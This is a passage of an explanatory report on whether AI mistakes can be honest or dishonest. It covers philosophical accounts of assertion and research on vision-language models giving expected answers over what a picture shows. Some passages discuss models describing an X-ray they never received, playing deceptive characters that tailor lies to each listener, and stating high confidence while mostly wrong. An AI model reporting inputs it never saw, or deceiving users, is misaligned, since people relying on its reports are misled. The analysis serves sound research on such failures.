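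The most demanding version of this argument goes back to Grice's account of what it takes for a speaker to mean something. The speaker must intend the listener to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of recognising it. A model without such intentions doesn't mean anything by "four", so its answer can't be a sincere or an insincere assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, "four" isn't even a false statement about the dog, though the user will read it as a statement.

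Bernard Williams raised a related doubt about machines in 1973. He thought machines could make assertions only in an impoverished sense, because asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. On this view, a speaker must be capable of insincerity to be credited with sincerity. A thermometer can't choose to misreport the temperature, so it deserves no credit for honesty when it is right.

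The Gricean requirement may be too strict, however. Williams and Bayne point out that children under three arguably can't form intentions about other people's recognition of their intentions, and that even adults may seldom do so in ordinary talk. Yet a young child who blames the dog for a broken vase seems to have said something false, whether or not the child can form such intentions.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They say that a person who says something false might believe it, be trying to deceive, or be making things up, but that only making things up applies literally to a chatbot. The underlying model continues text as its training suggests, so it can play a character that has beliefs and intentions, but it has none of its own. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022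 World Cup, it may say that France are the champions, because it is playing a well-informed, truthful character, and such a character would have said that in 2018.

Shanahan and colleagues can therefore keep the ordinary distinctions by applying them to the character, and they suggest a way to tell the cases apart:

- Making things up: if one generates the answer many times from the same input, its content varies widely.
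- Playing a character who is wrong in good faith: the answer stays much the same.
- Playing a deceiver: the answer may also stay the same within one conversation, but it changes with what the listener knows.

Their example of a deceiver is a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer lies to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lies.

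A model that answers "four" every time about the dog is playing a character who is wrong in good faith. A deceptive character might say "four" to a blind user and "five" to someone looking at the picture. With the missing X-ray, the model might place the shadow on the left lung in one response and on the right in the next, which would show that it was making the shadow up. Shanahan and colleagues find the same thing in twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object hasn't necessarily settled on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reply. A model that answers follow-up questions about an absent X-ray can build up a consistent picture in the same way.

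Their test, which treats stable answers as a sign of good faith, has a weakness when the input is missing. If pneumonia is the most common finding for the symptoms in the question, a model may report pneumonia every time, even though it never received an X-ray. Stable answers show that the model has a strong tendency to give them, but a strong expectation can produce that tendency just as well as an image can.

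Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument to base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no reinforcement learning. They say it is unclear how such training affects the role-play description, so it is uncertain how far their conclusions extend to the chatbots people use, which have had a great deal of it. They note that a chatbot could settle on an object in twenty questions by writing it down in a hidden monologue, and many current models do write out private reasoning. In his own summary, *Large Language Models* (Imperial College London), Shanahan accepts that changes to these systems could gradually make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to them more literally.

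### What a machine would need in order to assert

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion that a machine could meet, and neither mentions Gricean intentions. The system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because its outputs only have to be likely continuations of a text. Training a model to be correct, or to stay faithful to its sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that current models trained this way still fail the second.

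According to Williams and Bayne, sanctions on this view require that people keep track of whether the speaker is credible, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that users do keep track of models' credibility, and that training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to this, but they doubt that losing credibility is bad for a model. They compare a model to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The thermometer responds to feedback, but nobody would say that the reports had punished it.

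By this standard, current models can misdescribe a dog or an X-ray, but they can't assert anything about either. A user who catches a model inventing an X-ray can stop trusting it, and the developer can retrain it, but as far as anyone can show, neither is bad for the model. It is less clear why that should determine whether the model made an assertion. The user needs to know whether to believe the report, and that doesn't depend on whether a mistake would harm the model.

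Williams and Bayne defend an intermediate position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They think there are good reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously, because a chatbot presents some sentences as fact and others as fiction, and can defend, explain or take back a claim. But they accept that chatbots only partly meet the usual conditions of understanding, belief and responsiveness to norms. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day, and who is on the way to asserting things. Green and Michel reject such partial cases because they think that one either asserts something or doesn't.

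If models are proto-asserters, "honest" and "dishonest" might apply to them only in part. Parents who hear a toddler call a rhinoceros a dinosaur correct the child without accusing them of lying. Correction is a sensible response to "four", too, but the comparison doesn't show which wrong answers, if any, should be called dishonest.

### The developer as the speaker

Perhaps the speaker is the person or company behind the model, an idea Nickel (2013) considered in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

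Green and Michel develop this into an argument that some machines can make assertions as proxies. They imagine robots that patrol a German motorway for the police, measure speeds, question drivers about their circumstances and decide whether to issue a warning or a fine. When a robot tells a driver that he was speeding, it speaks for the police department. Green and Michel argue that it can do so without the elaborate intentions Grice described, if it has objectives and stays within the department's commitments. An objective, as they use the word, doesn't require consciousness. They claim only that such machines are technologically possible, not that anyone has built one.

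They also imagine that the robots' designers let them lie. If a driver contests the charge, the robot replies that its radar registered 10 km/h over the limit, whether or not it did. This resembles the missing X-ray case, where the machine also reports a reading its instrument never gave. But the robot's designers planned the false report, and the department could hardly deny responsibility for it. Developers generally don't plan for a model to describe absent images, and some train models not to.

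Suppose a hospital uses a model to write its X-ray reports and stands behind them. On Green and Michel's account, those reports could be the hospital's assertions. But the hospital has presumably committed itself only to reports on X-rays that exist, so a report on a missing X-ray may not be anybody's assertion, even though it is the report that most needs someone to answer for it. The hospital could make such reports its own assertions by accepting responsibility for everything the system sends out.

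General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this account because, as Williams and Bayne argue, they usually have no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf they speak. No employee of the developer has seen the picture of the dog or holds any view about its legs. If the developer were the speaker, Searle's condition would make every answer insincere, including "five". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a further problem. Commitments in conversation hold between particular speakers, and the user was talking to the chatbot. Making its owner responsible doesn't make the owner a participant in that conversation.

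Developers' own claims are easier to judge. A company that advertises a model as able to read X-rays makes an ordinary assertion, and the usual accounts of sincerity apply to it. If its staff know that the model describes X-rays it was never given, and the company doesn't mention this, customers can fairly complain that the company was dishonest, whether or not the model believes anything.

### Verdicts that don't need beliefs

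If models have no beliefs, the accounts of Searle, Mellor, Ridge and Stokke can't separate a sincere answer from an insincere one. Williamson's rule is that speakers should assert only what they know. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so a model without beliefs would break the rule with every answer, right or wrong. A rule that speakers should say only what is true would at least permit "five" and forbid "four", but it would also permit a lucky guess about a missing X-ray.

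Grice's rule about evidence is easier to adapt, because one can apply it to the input and the answer without mentioning belief. The X-ray report fails because the input contained no X-ray. "Four" fails if the picture clearly shows five legs and the system was able to use that information. A correct "four" for an ordinary dog can also fail if the system would have given the same answer whatever the picture showed, at least if the answer implied that it came from the picture.

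Accounts of assertion based on commitment can also avoid requiring the speaker to have beliefs. Green and Michel say that someone who asserts a claim commits to its truth and can be charged with error if it is false. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to apply this approach to language models, shifting attention to commitment and accountability. Such an account requires a party that can bear the commitment, but if the model can't, a hospital or a company could.

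OpenAI's definition of deception doesn't require beliefs either when it compares a response with the model's actions. By that test, the X-ray report is deceptive, and whether the answer "four" is deceptive depends on whether the legs in the picture affected the answer.

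## Whether models give their expectations too much weight

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog in a picture has may be reasoning soundly from a weak visual reading, or it may be miscalibrated, having given a strong reading too little weight. Some recent experiments help distinguish these cases by varying the picture or the expectation and recording how the answers change.

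### Objects that usually appear together

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, an early measure of how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture. It compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the picture. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and the other gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and there is no bench, a third of its objects are hallucinated. Captioning systems that scored better on the standard measures of the time didn't always hallucinate less. A language model would have predicted many of the hallucinated objects from the other words in the caption.

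Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Their test, POPE, chooses absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection of pictures, or from the objects that most often accompany the ones in the picture. They called the last group adversarial. Models generally did best on the random questions and worst on the adversarial ones, so they made more mistakes about absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture.

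The errors can still be reasonable. A fork is more likely to be on a table with a knife on it, and a sound reasoner with poor eyesight would make the same mistakes.

Current open models do well on POPE, but a high score doesn't require close inspection of the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that scored 94% to 98%. The models still got 76% to 81% right when the researchers blacked out three quarters of each picture, though accuracy fell to about chance with no picture. A quarter of the picture can be enough to recognise a kitchen, and guessing which objects are there works well when they are typical of the scene.

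Lan and colleagues then used an image editor to replace the object in question with an unrelated one. The right answer was now always "no", but the six models they tested said "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. Blacking out only the object's own pixels made most models say "yes" even more often. That result is less troubling, because a black shape where a baseball player's glove should be is still fair evidence of a glove, whereas an unrelated object there is evidence against one.

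### Seven kinds of altered picture

VLMBias, by Vo and colleagues, was the first test to show this tendency in models at its most extreme. One of its seven kinds of picture shows mammals with five legs and birds with three. VLMBias asks neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas earlier tests of this sort often put the expected answer in the question, for instance by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat.

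Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered pictures, all five identified the subjects and gave the usual counts without error. On the altered pictures used in the test, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the expected ones.

| Kind of picture | Typical alteration | Correct (%) | Expected answer (%) |
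|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that really do differ | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

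The average slightly overstates the models' accuracy because it includes the illusion pictures. Half of those were unaltered originals, for which the well-known answer is correct, and random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no illusion questions right. Accuracy on the other six kinds of picture averages about 11%.

The grids differ from the rest because no model could have learned the answer in advance. Vo and colleagues drew them from scratch, with the number of marks in each cell following a pattern except in one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56% of their answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern. A model can evidently form an expectation from the picture itself and follow it within the same answer.

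The models were also severely overconfident on altered pictures as a group. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how confident they were, the models' stated confidence averaged 91%, while their accuracy was about 18%.

Asking the models to be careful barely helped. Telling them to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. On some of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell as reasoning grew longer still. Vo and colleagues conclude that overthinking does harm, but the models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. o3 answered 36% of questions without reasoning first.

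Removing the background made the largest difference, raising accuracy by 21.09 points to 38.14% and cutting the share of expected answers by 40.58 points. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the surroundings prompt a model to give the familiar answer. However, they also cropped the animal pictures to the relevant part, which may have made the legs easier to see. Only about half of the expected answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones. The rest were replaced by other wrong numbers, so the models often couldn't count what was left.

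### Models of 2026

The newest large set of results comes from CounterCount, by Alzahrani and colleagues. CounterCount tests sixteen models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, they gave the expected count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time.

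The 17% and 50% scores come from tests too different to show that models improved over the year. CounterCount has no game boards or illusions, and many of its alterations are larger than a single extra leg. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did better on those, with 64.6%.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for these tests, so the figures may understate what the models can do. Switching it on for four open models added only 3.8 points on average. They didn't report this comparison for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which might gain more.

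It is unclear whether larger models rely more on expectations. Vo and colleagues found that they do in two families of open models from 2024 and 2025. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion version. Vo and colleagues suggest that the more a model knows, the more its knowledge can mislead it. But Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models counted better and gave the expected answer less often in every open family they tested except Gemma-3.

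The tendency also depends on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports results for altered pictures in five areas, from tests that included two leading models of 2025. On counting questions, GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the original pictures but 15.1% of the altered ones, and for 84.5% of the altered ones it gave the answer that fitted its expectation. On industrial pictures, it answered correctly for 72.6% of the originals and 85.1% of the altered ones, so it doesn't seem to have been following a strong expectation there.

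On medical pictures, GPT-5 was right about 31.5% of the altered versions and gave the expected answer on 66.3%. But it was right about only 60.8% of the unaltered ones, so these pictures were hard for it even without the changes. A model that has trouble reading an X-ray has more reason to rely on what X-rays usually show.

### Poor counting, unclear pictures and the human comparison

Poor counting alone may not explain why models miscount the legs of altered animals. In *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) gave open models pictures of plain shapes. The models were fairly accurate below ten objects, and their errors grew as the number rose towards fifty, so they should be able to count five legs. The strongest recent models also count ordinary scenes well. In the *Object Counting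 Benchmark* (2026) run by Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. These models are newer than the ones in CounterCount, and the scores don't show how they would do on altered animals.

Alzahrani and colleagues also argue that if models merely miscounted, their wrong answers would be spread over many numbers, whereas 77% of them were the expected count. This shows that expectation shapes the errors, but not that the models could count the parts and ignored the result. A sound reasoner that couldn't make out the legs would also answer "four" nearly every time. Poor counting and a strong expectation can both contribute, and the pattern of errors alone doesn't show how much each does.

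Another pattern in their results might reflect good inference, although it looks like bias. Models gave the expected count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part missing, but for only 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues think that missing parts are easier to overlook. But three visible legs are also weaker evidence of an unusual dog than five are, because a dog seen from the side often has one leg hidden behind another, whereas nothing ordinary explains a fifth leg. The researchers did check that the edited area was visible in each picture, but that information isn't available to the models.

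Unclear pictures are a less convincing explanation. Both groups of researchers inspected every altered photograph and rejected the doubtful ones. Moondream, a model of only 2 billion parameters that can count by marking the position of each object, got 74% of the VLMBias animals right, so the extra legs must be fairly easy to find. It also made little difference which company's image generator had made the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer for every animal, although another Gemini model had generated them, and GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than its rivals on logos made with GPT-4o.

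The comparison with people needs more care. Alzahrani and colleagues report human accuracy of 97.5% on altered pictures, but this is the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 people. If each person were right only 70% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Vo and colleagues measured individuals, showing 78 people ten animal pictures each. Those who saw each picture for two seconds answered correctly on about 94% of the altered ones.

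Even those people had an advantage, because half of their ten pictures were altered. After a few strange animals, anyone would start to check the legs, much as Bruner and Postman's students recognised trick cards faster once they had seen one. A model that gets each picture in a separate conversation can't learn from the earlier ones.

Alzahrani and colleagues nearly removed this advantage by warning the models that some images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they saw. The models' accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. People scored about 98% with or without the warning, so most of the gap remains.

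### Documents that contradict what a model learned

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou found that models often accept a document's wrong answer over their own right one, which suggests that they do not simply trust their own knowledge too much. The researchers gave six leading models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with documents in which they had changed the answer by a little or a lot. When a model had known the right answer, it still adopted the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time.

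The models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt it when they had been unsure of their own. A model that followed the odds calculation would do both, because an absurd dose is more likely to be a misprint than a slightly unusual one, and a model should give up an answer more readily when it is unsure of it. Even the 60% rate may be defensible, since most documents that people give to a model are correct, and Wu, Wu and Zou deliberately chose cases in which the document was wrong.

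Models don't always defer to text, however. Part of *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models told to answer from a passage do so when it contradicts common knowledge. Leading models often didn't, and larger ones weren't reliably better.

Models read numbers in a document almost perfectly, so the only uncertainty is whether the document is right. With a picture, there may also be uncertainty about what it shows. Models can abandon correct knowledge in favor of a printed figure, yet still answer "four" when a picture clearly shows a fifth leg. This suggests that the errors come partly from misreading pictures, and not only from a general tendency to favor prior knowledge over evidence.

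### What a clearer picture should do

A sound reasoner relies less on its expectation as the picture gets clearer. The odds rule from the start of this report can include a weight, w, for how much a reasoner makes of the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

When w is 1, this is the ordinary rule. When w is 0.5, the reasoner treats evidence of 10,000 to 1 as if it were 100 to 1. Suppose again that four legs are 10,000 times more likely than five before the reasoner sees the picture. The probability of "five" depends on how strongly the picture favours it.

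| Picture favours five by | Probability of five, w = 1 | Probability of five, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99% | 9% |
| 100,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 50% |

A reasoner that gives a picture too little weight and one that weights it properly both improve as the picture gets clearer, but the first needs a much clearer picture to reach the same answer. If a model's answers don't change at all as the evidence improves, it isn't using that evidence. A model might still give the picture too little weight even if its answers do change, and finding out would require knowing how strong its visual reading was.

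People pass this test because they rely on expectation much less when they have time to look. Participants in the study by Vo and colleagues got half of the altered animals right and gave the expected answer for 34% when they had only a fifth of a second to look. When they had two seconds, they gave the expected answer for only 5%.

The models showed no such shift when Vo and colleagues varied the size of the pictures. Accuracy over all seven kinds was 15.43% for pictures 384 pixels across and 18.28% for pictures three times as wide. The researchers conclude that the errors come from memorised knowledge, not a lack of detail. But enlarging a picture differs from giving someone longer to look at it. If the fifth leg was already clear at the smallest size, the larger sizes added almost no evidence, and even a perfect reasoner would have given the same answers.

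Making pictures worse gives a clearer result, and one more favourable to the models. Lan and colleagues looked beyond the final answer to the margin between the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no":

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% has a margin of 2.9, and one that gives it 60% has a margin of 0.4. Both answer "yes", so they score the same on accuracy. The margins shrank when the researchers covered or replaced the object being asked about, even when the answer stayed the same. The models were therefore using the evidence to some extent, and in the right direction. But their answers seldom expressed the added uncertainty. When Lan and colleagues mixed heavy noise into the pictures and allowed "unknown" as an answer, two of the seven models chose it about 80% of the time, and the other five rarely or never did.

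Another approach is to vary the strength of the expectation. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill a gap in a sentence about a picture, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the words alone, a model might say "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. They measured the strength of the expectation by dividing the probability of the model's text-only guess by the combined probability of that guess and the right word. Across 2,839 items, all five open models they tested made more errors when the expectation was stronger.

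That result alone doesn't show that the models gave the expectation too much weight, because a sound reasoner also makes more errors when its prior more strongly favors the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues also found that when models kept the wrong word after seeing the picture, they usually agreed that soccer was being played and that the women were playing it, but mostly failed to reject false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball. The models may have perceived the picture correctly and then made a bad decision. But their answers may also reflect the tendency of vision-language models to say "yes" to anything, since the right answer was "yes" to the first questions and "no" to the others. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because of this tendency.

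Their own, neater way of weakening the expectation was to blur everything in a picture except the parts to be counted. This made the animal harder to recognise but kept its legs sharp and the same size. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average, much less than the 21 points that Vo and colleagues gained by removing backgrounds. The models and pictures differ, so the comparison is rough, but some of the larger gain may have come from making the details easier to see. Blurring also can't hide the subject completely, since a paw or a feather can still reveal what it is.

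The most revealing results come from telling a model that its expectation is wrong. Vo and colleagues showed two models an ordinary animal and a five-legged one, and gave the correct leg count for each. They then asked about a new altered animal, with a hint that it had an unusual number of legs. The hint should remove nearly all of the prior for four. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, although it may sometimes have copied "five" from the example. The reasoning model o4-mini gave the expected answer in 13.04% of its replies, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30% because nearly four fifths of its answers were other wrong numbers.

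The two models gave much the same answers before the hint, apparently for different reasons. GPT-4.1 seems to have extracted usable information from many pictures but given its expectation more weight. o4-mini apparently extracted such poor information that "four" was close to the best answer it could give, and its mistake was to state that answer with great confidence. This suggests that some prior overrides happen because a model gives its expectation too much weight, while others are reasonable guesses based on poor visual information. To tell which is happening in a particular model, researchers need a measure of what it extracted from the picture that doesn't depend on its answer.

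## Whether a model registers the evidence it contradicts

A model that says the five-legged dog has four legs may still have registered the evidence, meaning that its internal activity encodes the correct count even though its answer doesn't use it. The answer would then be harder to excuse as misperception. Researchers look for this information with probes, small programs that learn to predict something about an input from a model's internal activity.

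### How a probe works

As a model processes a picture and a question, each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers, for every image patch and piece of text. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for object counts in these activations. They made four sets of 1,170 pictures with one to nine objects on a white background, and asked four small open models how many objects each picture contained. For each picture, they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and labelled it with the true count.

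A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible count. To read the probe, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching weight and adds up the products, which gives every count a score:

predicted count = the count c with the highest score w_c · x

Here x is the activation and w_c is the list of weights for count c. If the activation were (2, 3), and the weights were (1, 0) for four and (0, 1) for five, four would score 2 and five would score 3. The probe would predict five, regardless of the model's answer. Training leaves the model unchanged and uses 80% of the pictures to adjust the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels. The other 20% are used to test the probe.

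El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's own answer from the same activations. All but the crudest type of probe averaged above 80% on both tasks. The probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than those for the model's answer, and the two relied on largely different patterns in the activations. The researchers conclude that models often encode the right count but fail to express it.

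This may not carry over to the dog, because scattered shapes have no usual number for a model to expect. The objects also had a fixed size, so a probe could have learned to measure how much of the picture they covered rather than how many there were. Other probes predicted whether the model's answer was wrong. For the smallest model, these scored above 90% on F1, which combines the share of wrong answers that were flagged with the share of flagged answers that were wrong. But that model was wrong about three quarters of the time, so flagging every answer would score about 85%.

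### Changing the activity to see if the answer changes

A probe shows only that activations correlate with counts. To test whether a pattern affects the answer, researchers use steering, adding numbers to an activation while the model runs. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried this on their smallest model. They subtracted the probe's weights for the model's answer from its weights for the true count, then added a multiple of the difference to the activation. In the two-number example, steering from four to five means adding a multiple of (−1, 1). Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two others, while random additions didn't help.

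These patterns evidently influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose which pattern to add, so steering towards five might produce "five" even in a model that had never registered the true count. Steering towards a wrong count would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the pattern might do little more than make the model say a particular number.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, used a method that doesn't supply the model with the answer. They edited pictures of familiar objects to make, for instance, a blue strawberry. With the same picture, they asked a model what colour "this" strawberry is and what colour "most" strawberries are, and subtracted the activations for "most" from those for "this". They averaged the differences over all the pictures and added that average to the model's activations at several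 middle layers. This changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from what is usual for the object to what the picture showed.

A model can't learn from an average over many objects that this particular strawberry is blue, so it must have taken the colour from the picture. The size result is weaker evidence, because the model was choosing between only two objects and almost any disturbance could make it switch.

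Even without steering, expectation rarely overrode the picture when the three models in this study were asked about "this" object. They answered correctly for 82% to 94% of the altered pictures. They had more trouble ignoring the picture when asked about "most" such objects. LLaVA-Next correctly gave the usual colour only 38% of the time when shown an altered one. Golovanevsky and colleagues also converted activations from successive layers into words, as if the model had to answer at that point. On questions about "most" objects, the usual answer often ranked higher than the picture's answer until the late layers, where the order reversed.

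Counting legs may be harder than naming a colour because blue can be recognised from a single image patch, while counting five legs requires combining information from several. That would help explain why the same kind of model can recognise that a strawberry is blue but miss a fifth leg.

### What the image encoder detects

Other researchers have looked for the missing evidence at an earlier stage, in the encoder that turns the picture into numbers. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found with linear probes that encoders held enough information to solve simple geometric tasks that the full models failed. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with full models on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. In one task, the first picture has a dot, the second has four lettered dots, and the model must pick the letter that marks the same spot.

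The encoder was tested alone by comparing its output for the patches under the dots and choosing the closest match. With the DINOv2 encoder, this method was right 81.9% of the time. The full model, which contained the same unchanged encoder, was right 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models also chose each letter about as often as they did when the picture was blank, which suggests that they were falling back on a preference for certain letters.

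Direct comparison generally still worked on activations from the projector and the language model, so the information wasn't lost after the encoder. On most tasks, training the language model on 5,000 examples helped more than training the encoder or the projector. Fu and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the language model's ability to use the encoder's output.

However, the researchers supplied the positions of the dots and the instruction to compare them for the direct comparison, whereas the full model had to find the dots, connect them to letters and work out what to compare. The encoder's output was enough for someone who already knew the procedure. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) points to a similar difficulty. Models matched shapes much better when the shapes had names, although the models' internal features were sufficient either way. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes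 closed much of the gap.

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to object hallucination. They took questions that the model LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions, so they could measure how well each picture matched a phrase such as "A photo of a fork". These scores gave the right answer to 83% of the questions the full model had got wrong.

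That is much weaker evidence than it seems. If "present" is the positive answer, as is usual on POPE, the reported precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases and LLaVA-1.5 had overlooked it. Always answering "present" would have done almost as well as the encoder. The actual hallucinations are the cases where the object was absent, and the figures imply that the encoder recognised its absence in only about 15% of them.

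Even a good encoder reading wouldn't show what the whole model has concluded. A person's retina responds to many things the person never notices, and failing to mention them isn't lying. A poor encoder reading isn't conclusive either. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features and found that the language model could largely compensate.

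### Subtracting the expectation

Ren, Yu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gave to possible answers with and without the picture. The difference, on a standard measure, averaged 0.46 when the model was wrong and 1.20 when it was right. They take this as a sign that expectations dominate the wrong answers. But the difference would also be small if the model had picked up little from the picture, so the comparison can't separate a strong expectation from weak evidence.

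Their remedy, also called NoLan, changes how the model chooses each piece of its answer. The model computes a score for every candidate with the picture and again from the text alone, and then combines them:

new score = score with picture + α × (score with picture − score without picture)

In the simplest version α is 1. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so for two competing answers this means:

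new odds = (odds with picture)² / (odds without picture)

Suppose the model favours four by 10,000 to 1 without the picture and by 10 to 1 with it. The new odds for four are 10² / 10,000, or 1 to 100, so the model answers "five". Ren, Yu and colleagues describe this as suppressing the prior, but the formula leaves the prior unchanged and doubles the picture's weight in log odds. That is the right correction if the picture supported five by 1,000,000 to 1 and the model gave it only half its proper weight. If the picture supported five by only 1,000 to 1 and the model weighed it correctly, "four" was the better answer and the method replaced it with a worse one.

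A more elaborate version varies α between 0.8 and 1.6, using larger values when the picture makes less difference. NoLan raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 points, so some evidence from the picture evidently reached the final scores without deciding the answer. The method can't help with the failed X-ray upload, because the scores are the same with and without the picture.

### Attention and unused evidence

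A model might also miss the fifth leg because it draws too little on the patches that show it. Attention weights determine how much each step of the computation takes from each patch. In two of the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested on altered pictures, the parts to be counted got 35.2% and 19.6% more attention when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. The question's wording seems to matter less, since replacing "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed the results. Models apparently form their expectation by recognising the subject in the picture.

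To test whether more attention would help, the researchers added log 2 or log 3 to the attention scores of the relevant patches, which doubles or triples their weight before normalization. Some versions also hid the rest of the picture. Even with the best of 12 settings for each model, accuracy rose by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 open models. About half of the answers were originally wrong, so this corrected roughly one error in fifteen. Either attention is a small part of the problem or this is a crude way to improve attention. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models often attend to the right region and still answer wrongly.

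Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often the evidence is present in a model's activations when it errs. They asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs. Their probe converts the activations for an object's patches into a ranking of words, and checks whether the right word, such as "red", ranks above the alternatives. The patches come before the question in the sequence, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so these activations can't depend on the question. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Both checks were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

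Because a probe can falsely detect evidence, the researchers also calculated lower bounds on the share of errors in which the evidence was present. Both bounds assume that the probes would find no evidence at least as often when it is truly missing as when noise is added to the objects. For LLaVA-1.6, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of errors, and the published bound implies that this figure rose to about 69% with added noise. Under that assumption, evidence was missing in at most 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of the errors and present in at least 77.5%. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%.

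Increasing attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probes found something the model could use. Still, about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The images were also ordinary photographs, in which the expected answer is usually right.

### From "decodable" to "believed"

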